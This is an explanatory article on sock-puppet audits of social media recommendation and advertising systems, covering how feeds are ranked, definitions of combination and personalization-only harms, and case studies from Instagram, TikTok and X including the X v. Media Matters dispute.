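# Sock-puppet audits for harmful combinations in personalized AI systems

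## Test accounts, personalized feeds and harms that no single item shows

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers study an online platform from the outside by opening accounts that pose as ordinary users, letting them browse, and recording what the platform shows them. Each account is called a sock puppet, and the written description of the user it imitates (age, place, interests, habits) is its persona. A person can run the account by hand, but software usually does, often a script with fixed rules. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model read each post and decide how the persona would react. They ran 1,120 such accounts on the social network X after the 2024 US election.

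Researchers use sock puppets because platforms use data about each person to choose what that person sees. An outsider sees only their own version of the site, and some harms may exist only in what other people see. An advertisement that is acceptable by itself can do harm beside a particular video, and a video can be harmless to most viewers but bad for the few to whom the platform keeps showing it. It is disputed whether sock puppets can find such harms reliably, and the dispute is partly about how feeds work.

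### How a platform fills a feed

Large platforms commonly rank content by predicting what a user will do with it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists the steps for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The software gathers all available posts except those already flagged for breaking the rules, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each one, using records such as how many seconds the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days or how often they scrolled quickly past a given friend's posts. Each post gets a score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

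The arithmetic is easier to see at X, which released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and updated it in May. X computes the score of a post as

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

where each P is the predicted probability that this user will take some action on the post, and each w is a weight. Likes and reposts raise the score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. The model scores every post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps the scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. A later step marks down repeated authors for the sake of variety. No term in the formula depends on what the post will sit next to.

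Facebook chooses advertisements separately from posts. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* describes the finished feed as a mix of two rankings, one for posts from a user's connections and one for recommended posts, with advertisements added. According to Meta (2024), its advertising system first cuts tens of millions of candidate advertisements to a few thousand, which larger models then rank. An auction then decides which advertisement fills each available position in the feed. The highest bidder does not always win because, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta also weighs the quality of the advertisement and the chance that this user will engage with it.

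Separate systems can still draw on the same behavior. Meta trains its large advertising model, GEM, on how people engage with both ordinary posts and advertisements (Meta, 2025). Meta (2026) reports that by August 2026 GEM was the foundation model for advertising recommendations on both Facebook and Instagram. What a person lingers on may therefore influence both the next post and the next advertisement they see. If someone has money trouble, both systems may detect signs of it without coordinating what they show.

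Some advertising bypasses the advertising system. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, audited TikTok in December 2025 with accounts posing as teenagers and young adults. They distinguished advertisements that TikTok sells from commercial posts, such as a paid endorsement by an influencer, which the ordinary recommender shows like any other video. Unlabeled commercial posts made up 55.8 percent of all the advertising shown to these accounts, so the recommender alone could also produce a harmful pair.

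### Who checks the pair

Platforms mostly review what they show one item at a time. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company starts reviewing an ad before it runs, relies mainly on automated tools, and may check the ad's images, video, text, targeting and landing page. Posts are checked separately against the content rules. Neither check can account for what will appear next to the ad or post, because that pairing is created only when a particular person opens the app, and it may never occur again.

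Some checks on pairs of items exist, and they serve advertisers. The trade term is brand safety, which Griffin (2023) defines in *From brand safety to suitability* as the measures advertisers take to avoid content that reflects badly on their brands. X's *3rd-Party Brand Safety Measurement Is Now Live* describes controls that keep an advertisement from appearing directly above or below posts with keywords the advertiser has chosen. Meta's *Brand Safety and Suitability* covers similar tools. Google keeps advertisements on YouTube away from categories such as terrorist acts and nudity and offers advertisers further exclusions, but it cautions in *About content suitability* that it cannot guarantee to exclude all related content.

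A betting company has little reason to put "debt" on its list of blocked keywords, because debt advice is respectable content and does the brand no obvious harm. None of these controls tests whether showing a betting ad with debt advice could harm the person who sees them. Platforms may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't tell.

AdExchanger's *Facebook Has Fewer Brand Safety Controls For News Feed Ads* quotes Erik Geisler, then a Facebook executive, as saying that the company did not believe adjacency mattered "in certain environments". Facebook's view was that people do not connect the ads they scroll past with the posts above and below. Geisler referred to internal research, but Facebook declined to share details. If this view is right, some harmful pairs do less damage than they appear to. But it concerns what people think of a brand, which is different from how a person in difficulty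 acts after seeing such a pair.

### Five kinds of audit

The word "audit" here comes from research on discrimination more than from accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names and compared the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing something similar to internet platforms and described five designs:

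- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself, which companies seldom disclose and which may misbehave only in combination with particular data.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey people about their normal use of a platform, which disturbs nothing but relies on memory and makes causes hard to establish.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries to the platform and saves the results, without behaving as a user would.
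- In a sock-puppet audit, programs impersonate users, which gives researchers control over what the platform learns about each one but requires deception.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers take the place of the programs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, kept the sock puppet in its list of audit designs for regulators and added one that collects data through a platform's programming interface. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely because they expected anyone running fake accounts to face legal trouble. They did see one advantage in sock puppets that is directly relevant to hidden harms: researchers can give an account a trait that real people may not want to discuss with them, such as poverty or HIV infection.

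Sock-puppet audits of personalized feeds only work if an account's behavior changes what the platform shows it. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested this by having each account watch 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics. The topic's share of YouTube homepage recommendations rose significantly, though never past half. The suggestions beside a playing video changed much less. An audit that finds nothing may therefore have checked a part of the platform where the account's behavior has little effect.

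### Two harms, defined

The following notation distinguishes the two harms. Let u be a user, including circumstances that the platform may not know about, let x be a piece of content, and let y be an advertisement. Then h(x) is the harm that x does to a typical viewer, h(x | u) is the harm it does to u, and h(x, y | u) is the harm to u of seeing x and y together. T is the level of harm at which a reviewer would reject an item.

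A harmful combination is then a case in which

h(x) < T and h(y) < T, but h(x, y | u) ≥ T.

In an invented example, harm is scored from 0 to 10 and T is set at 5. A charity posts a video on how to deal with debt, which scores 0. A licensed bookmaker advertises a free bet to adults, which scores 3. The user is a man who has gambled away his savings and is watching the video to find a way out. The advertisement appears directly below the video, when he is most anxious about money, and for him the two together score 7. One reviewer passes the video as helpful, and another passes the advertisement as lawful. Both apply their rules correctly, but neither assesses the two items together.

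To show that the pairing itself matters, a researcher has to compare h(x, y | u) with h(y | u), the harm of the advertisement to the same user when it appears beside other items. If the free bet would score 7 for this man wherever it appeared, even beside a recipe, then the debt video adds no harm, and the problem is showing him betting advertisements at all.

A personalization-only harm needs no second item. Write p(x | u) for the probability that x fills a given slot in u's feed, and d for a default account with no particular history. The harm exists where

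h(x | u) ≥ T and p(x | u) > p(x | d).

In the clearest cases p(x | d) is close to zero, so a default account would almost never meet the item. Suppose a video about a strict fasting routine scores 2 for most viewers and 8 for a woman recovering from an eating disorder. She tends to linger on such videos, and they come to fill one slot in 20 of her feed, against one in 1,000 for a default account. A reviewer who watches the video estimates h(x), finds it low and lets the video through. The reviewer has no access to h(x | u), and p(x | u) is not a property of the video. Removing the video for everyone might well be the wrong response.

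Solarova and colleagues made a real comparison of this kind. For their account posing as a 16-year-old girl interested in beauty, 91.9 percent of the commercial posts outside TikTok's own advertising system were about beauty, compared with 5.6 percent for the teenage accounts with other interests. They used those other accounts as the baseline instead of a blank one, but the logic is the same, and a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. The gap is evidence about p. For h, the researchers relied on earlier studies linking appearance-related content to poor body image in girls.

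That division of labor is unavoidable because a sock puppet cannot lose savings or relapse into an illness. It can record that the free bet appeared under the debt video, and how often, but the judgment that this would hurt someone must come from another source.

### Whether a harm can occur, and how often

One recorded pairing proves that the pairing can occur, which is enough to refute a company's claim that it cannot. It reveals very little about prevalence, the share of real users' slots in which the harm occurs. Sandvig and colleagues illustrate this with an episode from 2012, when some YouTube uploaders gave their videos suggestive thumbnails and marked them as responses to popular topical videos, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend them to people watching the news. A single recommendation of this kind could have any number of causes. They argue that it becomes a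 public problem if it is part of a widespread pattern.

Prevalence has two ingredients:

prevalence = Σ s(u) × r(u)

Here r(u) is the rate at which users of type u encounter the harm, and s(u) is the share of all slots that belong to users of that type. A sock-puppet audit estimates r for its personas but does not estimate s.

Made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 1 percent of users are in serious debt, and that debt advice fills 10 percent of their content slots and betting 10 percent of their advertising slots. For everyone else both figures are 0.1 percent. Suppose also that everyone sees the same number of slots, and that for any given user the two systems choose independently. Someone in debt then meets the pairing once in 100 adjacent slots, and anyone else once in a million. Over the whole population it comes to about one in 10,000. (Multiplying the average rates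 of the two systems would give one in 250,000, which is about 25 times too low, because it ignores the fact that the same people are getting both.)

A default account would almost certainly miss this pairing. A faithful persona would probably record it within 300 tries, but a careless reader might then conclude that one pairing in 100 on the platform is harmful. An exaggerated persona, which watches only debt videos and clicks on every betting advertisement, might record it in one slot in ten, but it would not resemble any real user.

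### Three positions

Some people argue that sock-puppet audits find harms that outsiders can't see any other way, and they draw much of their evidence from tests on Instagram. Critics reply that the audits produce the results they report, by steering an account toward a harmful combination until the platform delivers it. Others would instead study real users, whose feeds and circumstances are not invented.

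People who hold these views disagree first about design, especially whether a comparison, such as one between matched accounts that differ in only one attribute, can show that personalization caused a difference in output. They also disagree about whether auditors can afford enough accounts to measure a pairing that appears once in 10,000 slots, whether a second team repeating the audit a month later would find the same thing, and whether deceiving a platform is legal and ethical. The same questions arise with AI assistants that carry advertisements and remember their users, where the "content" beside the advertisement may be an answer written for one person.

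## The case for test accounts as the way to expose hidden harms

Auditors' main argument for test accounts is that a single recorded exception disproves a company's promise about what people will not see. Companies tell parents that they keep certain material away from children, and they tell advertisers that their brands will not appear beside certain videos. Because such a promise covers every account, an auditor can refute it without a random sample of users or an estimate of how often exceptions occur, which outsiders can rarely get.

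How much one example proves depends on the wording of the company's claim. If the company claims only that an outcome is rare, one example doesn't refute it, and Google's caution that it cannot guarantee to exclude all related content is close to irrefutable. Platforms make firmer claims, especially about children, and *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined what they tell the public. In 9to5Mac's *Major brands suspend Instagram advertising*, Ben Lovejoy applied the same reasoning to promises made to advertisers. He conceded that a test can seek out edge cases, but argued that the accounts it imitates really exist and that companies must keep their promises even in those cases.

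Test accounts also have practical advantages. An auditor can use them without the company's permission, so the company can't pick the date of the test or narrow its scope. Test accounts also spare real children from watching the material. A crowdsourced audit of what Instagram recommends to 13-year-olds would need 13-year-old participants, who would see the videos that worried the researchers if the audit found them.

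The auditor also knows everything the account has done. When a real teenager's feed fills with videos about self-harm, a researcher has to reconstruct months of searching and watching to guess why. A new account on a new phone has no such history. Dublin City University's *Recommending Toxicity* used ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts posed as boys of 16 and 18 who looked for gym, sports and gaming videos, and two more posed as boys of the same ages who looked for anti-feminist influencers. The fifth account was a control that looked for nothing in particular.

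### Instagram Reels in 2023

A Wall Street Journal test resembles the invented case of the bookmaker and the debt video because it recorded both the content and the advertisement next to it. Jeff Horwitz and Katherine Blunt published the results on November 27, 2023. The newspaper had noticed that young gymnasts and cheerleaders on Instagram often had thousands of followers, including large numbers of adult men, and that many of these followers had shown an interest in sexual content. The test persona was a copy of an existing user.

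The reporters registered their test accounts as adults on newly bought devices. At first they followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage and preteen influencers. According to the Journal's article, which Fox Business carried as *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*, this was enough for Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, to begin recommending accounts that promoted adult sexual content. After the reporters also followed some of the users who followed the same girls, the recommendations mixed adult pornography with videos that sexualized children.

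Advertisements for well-known brands ran throughout. One for the dating app Bumble appeared between a sexualized video of a life-size doll and a video of a young girl. Another, for Pizza Hut, came right after a clip that showed a man and a girl on a bed, his arm around her. The caption gave her age as ten. The Journal also found advertisements for Walmart, Disney, Match Group (the company behind Tinder), Hims (a seller of erectile-dysfunction drugs), Meta's WhatsApp and the Journal itself beside inappropriate videos.

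Other advertisements looked less accidental. The accounts regularly received promotions for livestreams with adult nudity, massage parlors offering sex and AI chatbots built for cybersex, all of which Meta's rules are supposed to prohibit. The Journal took this as a sign that Meta was targeting some advertising at users interested in sex. If so, the systems that chose the advertisements and the videos had both detected the accounts' apparent interest in sex.

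The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a nonprofit, separately ran similar tests and got similar results. It also concluded that Instagram was regularly recommending pictures and videos of clothed children who appear in a US database of confirmed child abuse material. A reviewer looking at one of those pictures alone would see only a clothed child. The Journal had told Meta about its own findings in August, but the Canadian Centre was still getting the same kind of recommendations in mid-November.

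Match began canceling ads for some of its apps in October, and later halted all advertising on Reels and stopped promoting its major brands anywhere on Meta's platforms. Bumble suspended its advertising across Meta. Disney said it had pressed Meta and other platforms for better controls, and Hims said it would do the same. Walmart declined to comment. Meta told the companies that it was investigating and would pay an outside firm to audit how often their ads ran beside unacceptable content.

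Meta's public reply was that the Journal's results came from a "manufactured experience" and did not represent what billions of people see. It told 9to5Mac that on Instagram only 3 to 4 views in every 10,000 were of content that broke its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity. (X, which faced a comparable test by the watchdog group Media Matters that month, sued the group.)

Meta's figure and the Journal's finding can both be right. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a feed in which half the videos break the rules, and that everyone watches the same amount. Those users add only half a rule-breaking view per 10,000 to the average, so a low average cannot rule out a terrible feed for a few people. Meta said it was taking down tens of thousands of suspicious accounts each month, which suggests that such users exist. But the Journal's article doesn't give the number of slots the reporters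 recorded, the number that were bad, or a rate even for this persona.

Only Meta knew how many times it had shown an advertisement next to adult content against the advertiser's wishes. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2023), nine members of Congress asked the company for that number and asked whether advertisers could see a random sample of what their money had supported. They probably would not have asked either question without the test accounts.

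### What kind of harm the Journal found

The Journal's feeds contained more than one kind of harm. The adult pornography and the prohibited advertisements were harmful items, since they broke Instagram's rules regardless of who was watching.

The sequence of videos is a better candidate for a true combination. A clip of a girl at a gymnastics meet would pass any review, and so might a suggestive clip of an adult performer. If Instagram alternates the two for a man who follows only young girls, it presents the girl to him as a sexual object. Two former employees told the Journal that shortly before Reels launched in 2020, Meta's safety staff warned that it would chain videos of children together with inappropriate content. The staff said Meta should either improve detection or not recommend any videos showing children. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, said the company did neither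 at the time. A Meta vice president disputed that the company had neglected child safety, and said it had tested Reels for nearly a year with robust controls.

The Pizza Hut commercial and the video it followed were also a combination, at least if the video would have passed review alone. The pairing damaged the brand and helped pay for a feed that exploited the children in it. Lianna McDonald, the Canadian Centre's executive director, called it disturbing that major companies' advertisements were subsidizing the process. The viewer, the u in h(x, y | u), was not the person harmed, since an adult who seeks out such videos is probably no worse off for also seeing a pizza advertisement.

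The evidence that personalization caused this is good but incomplete. The recommendations changed when the reporters changed whom they followed, and current and former Meta employees said that once Instagram identifies an interest, it pushes more related content. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that niche content gives a recommender "a much stronger signal than general interest content". The Journal did not report a control, such as a new adult account that followed adult gymnasts. Without one, nobody can say how much of the sexual material Instagram would have recommended to any new adult account.

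### Accounts set to age 13

In 2024 the Journal worked with Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, on a test that gave the platform less information about its users. Over seven months ending in June, they created several Instagram accounts with the age set to 13. According to Quartz, these accounts followed nobody and searched for nothing. Instagram first showed them comedy, cars and stunts, which they scrolled past. When a sexual video appeared, they watched it to the end, but they never liked or saved one, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13, Study Finds*.

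Instagram recommended sexual videos to the test accounts within three minutes of viewing. Within 20 minutes, posts from online sex workers filled their feeds, and after half an hour one account received several explicit videos about sex acts. Instagram largely stopped recommending comedy and stunts.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". He also said the company had meaningfully reduced the amount of sensitive content that teenagers might see. Stone has a point about the viewing pattern, since few 13-year-olds would skip every comedy video and finish every sexual one. But Meta's own staff thought a similar test worth running in 2021, and they got similar results. An internal analysis the following year found that Instagram showed more pornography, gore and hate speech to young users than to adults.

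Edelson and the Journal repeated the test on TikTok and Snapchat, and neither showed the new teenage accounts sex-heavy feeds. Their TikTok test was close to a matched-accounts design. New accounts with adult ages that watched racy videos to the end began to receive more of them. Teenage accounts that behaved the same way "virtually never saw such material", even when one of them searched for adult performers, followed them and liked their videos. Because the behavior was the same, the stated age is the obvious explanation for the difference. TikTok credited its stricter standards for minors and its greater willingness to block some harmless videos by mistake.

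The TikTok result is a single case, but it is enough to show that a feed driven by viewing time can keep sexual videos away from teenagers. It is also evidence against the complaint that sock puppets always find what they are looking for, since the researchers searched TikTok quite hard and found almost nothing.

These tests found two of the harms. One of the Instagram videos showed nudity, which makes it a harmful item for any audience. Most of the others, as the Journal described them, were suggestive clips that might be acceptable for an adult but not for a 13-year-old. Instagram recommended more of these clips as the accounts kept watching, and that increase looks like a personalization-only harm. The first few sexual videos don't, because the accounts had done almost nothing to attract them and a default teenage account would presumably have been shown them too. The tests did not cover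 advertisements, and they found no harmful combination of items.

### Safety features that platforms advertise

By 2026 Edelson had moved from testing feeds to testing platforms' safety promises. In June, she and four colleagues, including the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar, released a report on the child safety tools that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube advertise. The team described it in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* as the first independent audit of these tools. They set up fake teenage and adult accounts on each platform and tested 86 features, such as search filters and limits on messages from strangers.

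Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* lists four requirements for a feature to pass. It had to do what the company claimed, be something a child could come across in ordinary use, be on by default or easy to turn on, and keep working under normal teenage behavior. Thirty-five features passed and 51 failed. The researchers classed nine of the failures as "missing" because they could not trigger them even by following the company's instructions. They classed 34 as "broken", meaning that the feature defeated its own purpose or that a user could get around it trivially, and 12 of these were also "buried" under layers of settings. The other eight worked but were buried.

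The rules affect the headline figure. A parent may not care whether a tool is faulty or merely impossible to find, but an engineer would. If the eight features that were only buried count as working, the failures drop to 43, exactly half of the total. Chen (2026), in *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, gave the proportion that way. By platform, the university counted failures in 8 of 11 features on Snapchat, 20 of 29 on Instagram, 12 of 24 on TikTok and 10 of 22 on YouTube. (These add up to 50, one short of its total.)

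Some failures were serious regardless of the exact count. TikTok is supposed to stop minors from looking up self-harm or eating disorders, but it suggested such searches to the researchers' teenage account, using phrases from communities that promote anorexia. Instagram's prompt asking users to reconsider an abusive comment did not appear when one teenage account plainly bullied another. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* lists tools that failed to stop adults from messaging teenagers. But Instagram did make new teenage accounts private automatically, and TikTok's version for children under 13 allowed no comments or messages.

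TikTok replied that its internal review "confirms these features are working as intended" and offered to help the researchers understand the app. YouTube cited its parental controls and said 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. Neither company disputed a particular result in the replies the university printed. Parents' confidence is also weak evidence that a filter works, since parents rarely see what gets through.

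Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts Fail to Protect Children, Safety Tools Testing Reveals* (2025), an earlier audit with Béjar, covered only Instagram. It rated 64 percent of the tools tested "ineffective" and only 17 percent as working. The 2026 audit passed 9 of Instagram's 29 features, or 31 percent, but this is evidence of progress only if both audits used the same list of features and the same pass mark. Edelson wanted a method that others could continue to use, and she said in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* that the team had hoped to develop one that would serve more than a single report.

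This audit is the clearest example of arguing from a single instance, and it has little to do with personalization. When a bullying prompt fails to appear, neither tailoring nor a second item is involved. The researchers needed test accounts because many of the features exist only for users registered as minors. TikTok's search suggestions were harmful items, at least for a child. They would be a personalization-only harm if the account's earlier activity had prompted them, but showing that would require a second teenage account with a different history.

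### "The Looks Trap"

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, has used test accounts on TikTok for years. Its report *Deadly by Design* (2022) compared "standard" teenage accounts with "vulnerable" ones and found that TikTok recommended 12 times as many self-harm videos to the vulnerable accounts. Whatever its other weaknesses, the comparison was designed to test personalization directly.

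The group's 2026 investigation, *The Looks Trap*, examined "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes with extreme diets or unregulated drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The researchers used the accounts to pause on and like videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, imitating boys who were anxious about their bodies. Over two hours of scrolling, they collected 6,781 recommended posts.

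Harmful looksmaxxing content appeared within eight minutes, and one account received suicide or self-harm content within five. In the second hour, seven in ten recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's rules by the group's count. Five of the six accounts received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and three received several in a row toward the end. TikTok had kept sexual videos away from teenage accounts in the 2024 test, so how well it protects teenagers seems to depend heavily on the subject.

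The group's finding that TikTok recommended 19 times as many suicide and self-harm posts in the second hour as in the first needs careful interpretation. Faisal reports the group's view that the algorithm itself drove the escalation. But Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the campaign page for the investigation, says the increase came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety", so the accounts' behavior had changed too. It is alarming that TikTok responded to a boy who seemed to be getting worse by recommending more dangerous material, but this doesn't show that the feed escalates when the user's behavior stays the same. The ratio also means little without the number of such posts in the first hour. With about 3,400 posts an hour across the six accounts, a 19-fold rise could be from 1 post to 19 or from 20 to 380.

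Posts that broke TikTok's rules were harmful items, and they increased as the accounts showed more anxiety. This increase points to a personalization-only harm, although a control account with other interests would make the case stronger. Plan International UK, a children's charity, tried something closer to this comparison with six fake TikTok accounts. Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people 'how they should look and behave'* reports that the feeds became "clearly gendered within the first 20 minutes", with beauty standards in the girls' feeds and misogyny in the boys'.

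*The Looks Trap* may also contain a combination that its headline figures do not show. If 70 percent of second-hour posts were about bodies and 25 percent of all posts broke the rules, then at least 45 percent were about bodies and broke no rule. A reviewer would have been right to pass each of these posts, but seeing several hundred in an hour could harm a boy who already dislikes his body in a way that no single post would. The test did not examine the advertisements beside the posts, whereas Solarova and colleagues counted the advertising that TikTok showed to teenage accounts.

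TikTok objected that the experiment did not reflect how real teenagers typically use the platform, and that six simulated accounts could not represent everyone's experience. TikTok is right that six accounts cannot show how common the problem is, but they are enough to show that it recommends posts its own rules forbid. Whether the accounts behaved like real teenagers is harder to judge from the test alone. In October, *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) described a survey of English secondary school students that gives the auditors some outside support. About one in three students had come across self-harm content online in the past month, most of them without looking for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. Real teenagers do, then, meet this material the way the test accounts did, though they may see far less of it, because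 the survey counted students who had seen even a single post that month.

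## The case that harmful pairings are manufactured by the test

Meta and TikTok both called the tests of their feeds artificial, but neither backed this up by publishing its own records of what the test accounts had done. X did so in a lawsuit against Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. X's account is one party's version of events, but it is the most detailed case any platform has made against a sock-puppet audit.

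On November 16, 2023, Eric Hananoki of Media Matters reported that X "has been placing ads" for Apple, IBM, Oracle, the television channel Bravo and Comcast's Xfinity next to pro-Nazi posts. Apple, IBM, Comcast and NBCUniversal, which owns Bravo, stopped advertising on X, but Oracle did not. Four days after the article appeared, X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas.

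### What X says the account did

In X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023), the company describes the test as a series of steps, which it says it reconstructed from internal data:

1. Media Matters used an account that was more than 30 days old, which avoided a filter that X applies to advertising for new users.
2. The account followed only 30 users, while a typical active user follows 219. All 30 were either known for extreme content or belonged to large advertisers.
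3. This did not produce the pairings, so Media Matters kept scrolling and refreshing until the account was seeing 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user.
4. Media Matters took screenshots that showed only the advertisement and the extremist post, without the posts above and below.
5. It set the account to private, so that nobody could see whom it followed, and its article mentioned none of these steps.

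According to X, only one of its more than 500 million monthly users saw the advertisements for IBM, Comcast and Oracle beside the posts in the article, and that user was Media Matters. Two users saw Apple's advertisement beside such a post, and at least one of them was Media Matters. X argues that a fair report would have followed real users and documented what they saw.

Some of these steps matter much more than others. The account's age hardly distorts the test, since most real users have presumably been on X for more than a month. An auditor who wants to see what those users see should use an older account too.

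Critics can fairly object that heavy refreshing made the test account find the pairings faster, but it does not necessarily change the share of advertisements that appear beside a pro-Nazi post. If that share stays constant, someone who follows the same 30 users and scrolls at a normal pace will see in about 14 hours what the test account saw in one. The share could change, however, because an account that refreshes constantly might use up the advertisements X would normally show it and start receiving others.

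The choice of whom to follow is the most serious problem. Some people follow neo-Nazis, but probably very few follow only neo-Nazis, IBM and Comcast. X says it shows advertisements related to topics users have shown interest in, so following IBM and Comcast may have attracted their advertisements. X does not say how large that effect was.

By a rough calculation, the other distortions could raise the number of pairings per hour by a factor of about 100. Suppose that 15 of the 30 followed accounts were extremist, every account posted equally often, and the feed contained only posts from followed accounts. Half the posts in the test feed would then be extremist. For someone who follows the same 15 extremists among 219 accounts, the share would be about 7 percent, making a pairing about one-seventh as likely for each advertisement. This person also sees about one-fourteenth as many advertisements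 per hour. Multiplying the two differences gives the factor of about 100.

If the test account found one pairing an hour, this more ordinary user would meet one in every 100 hours on X, or one every six or seven months at half an hour a day. If 10,000 people used X this way, they would see about 50 such pairings a day in total. These figures are invented and leave out any effect of following the brands, but they suggest that a test can overstate one person's exposure a hundredfold and still detect something that happens to real people every day.

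### One in 110 million

X's most striking number is the share of a day's impressions that the pairings represented. An impression is one showing of an item to one user. X puts the share at 0.0000009090909 percent, which converts as follows:

0.0000009090909 ÷ 100 = 9.090909 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1 ÷ 110,000,000

So X is claiming about one impression in 110 million. It does not give the two numbers it divided, but the digits repeat as they do in one-eleventh, which suggests that both numbers were round, such as 5 and 550 million, or 50 and 5.5 billion.

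Like Meta's average for Instagram, this is a prevalence for the whole platform, and it can hide a high rate among a few users. Almost nobody on X follows neo-Nazi accounts, so nearly all of the impressions in X's denominator went to feeds where the pairing had little chance of occurring. Let n be the number of pairings in a day, N the number of impressions on all of X, and F the number of impressions in the feeds of people who follow such accounts. If all the pairings occur in those feeds, then

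n/F = (n/N) ÷ (F/N)

The rate for these users is X's figure divided by their share of all impressions. Only X knows that share, so the shares below are made up.

| Share of X's impressions in such feeds | Rate of pairings within them |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 110 |

The same number of pairings can therefore give a negligible rate or a fairly high one, depending on whose feeds are counted. The top row is relevant to an advertiser who wants to know what its whole budget buys, but one of the lower rows is more relevant to someone asking what X shows to people drawn to neo-Nazi content. Dividing by 500 million monthly users has the same weakness, because most of those users had little chance of seeing the posts.

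X has a good answer to this, which is that no authentic user saw the IBM, Comcast or Oracle pairings. If so, the rate among real followers of such accounts was zero that day. But how much that zero shows depends on how many advertisements those followers saw. If they saw only 3,000 in total, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no pairings even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. If they saw 300 million, a zero would be strong evidence for X. X is also less definite elsewhere in its complaint, where it says that "most or all" of the pairings reached nobody else and that no authentic user "has been confirmed" to have seen one. X leaves open whether Apple's second viewer was a real person.

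The numerator is also narrow, because X counted only how often particular companies' advertisements appeared beside the particular posts in the article. An airline's advertisement next to the same post would not count, and neither would an IBM advertisement next to a different pro-Nazi post. Almost any specific pairing of an advertisement with a post, harmful or harmless, is rare on a platform of X's size.

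In the same complaint, X says that 99 percent of its measured advertising in 2023 appeared next to content above the "brand safety floor", a minimum standard set by an advertising industry body, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. In 110 million measured placements, the remaining 1 percent would be about 1.1 million, whereas X's figure for the pairings in the article would give one. The comparison is loose, because the floor covers more than pro-Nazi posts and 99 percent is probably rounded. Even so, it shows that the rate of harmful pairings depends heavily on which content is counted as harmful.

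### Media Matters' reply

Media Matters asked the court to dismiss the case, in a motion that Techdirt's *Media Matters’ Very Strong Response To Elon Musk’s Very Dumb Lawsuit* quotes at length. It mainly argued that the screenshots are real. X had not accused anyone of fabricating them and had acknowledged that such pairings can occur. Media Matters also said that its articles made no claim about how often the pairings occur.

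X says that, besides the blocking tools it offers advertisers, it has default protections to keep advertisements away from content that breaks its rules. It also says that its safeguards "prevent" the platform from displaying content in the way Media Matters achieved. Media Matters replied that if the safeguards worked, it could not have produced the pairings, because it had no control over X's algorithm or ad placement. Following accounts and refreshing a feed are ordinary features of the site.

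This reply works well against the charge that Media Matters created the pairings. X's software chose the advertisements and their positions, and the screenshots disprove X's claim that safeguards prevent such pairings. X could have claimed less. Techdirt, whose commentary is openly hostile to the company, wrote that X could reasonably have said publicly that Media Matters had followed Nazis and refreshed until advertisements appeared, that such pairings were extremely rare, and that X was working to reduce them.

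The reply is weaker on what readers would have understood, because an article can suggest that something is common without making an explicit claim about frequency. "Has been placing ads" sounds like a regular practice, and few readers would guess that it was based on an account with 30 follows and a lot of refreshing.

It is less clear that this impression drove the advertisers away. IBM called the situation "entirely unacceptable", and a company may well object to even one advertisement beside praise of Hitler. The article also appeared a day after Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X notes that Lionsgate, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony left although the article did not feature them. X takes this as a sign of how much damage the article did, but these companies could equally have been reacting to Musk.

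### Three years in court

The rulings have mostly concerned where the case should be heard and what evidence each side must hand over. As of the Fifth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on venue, no court had decided whether the article was false or the test was misleading.

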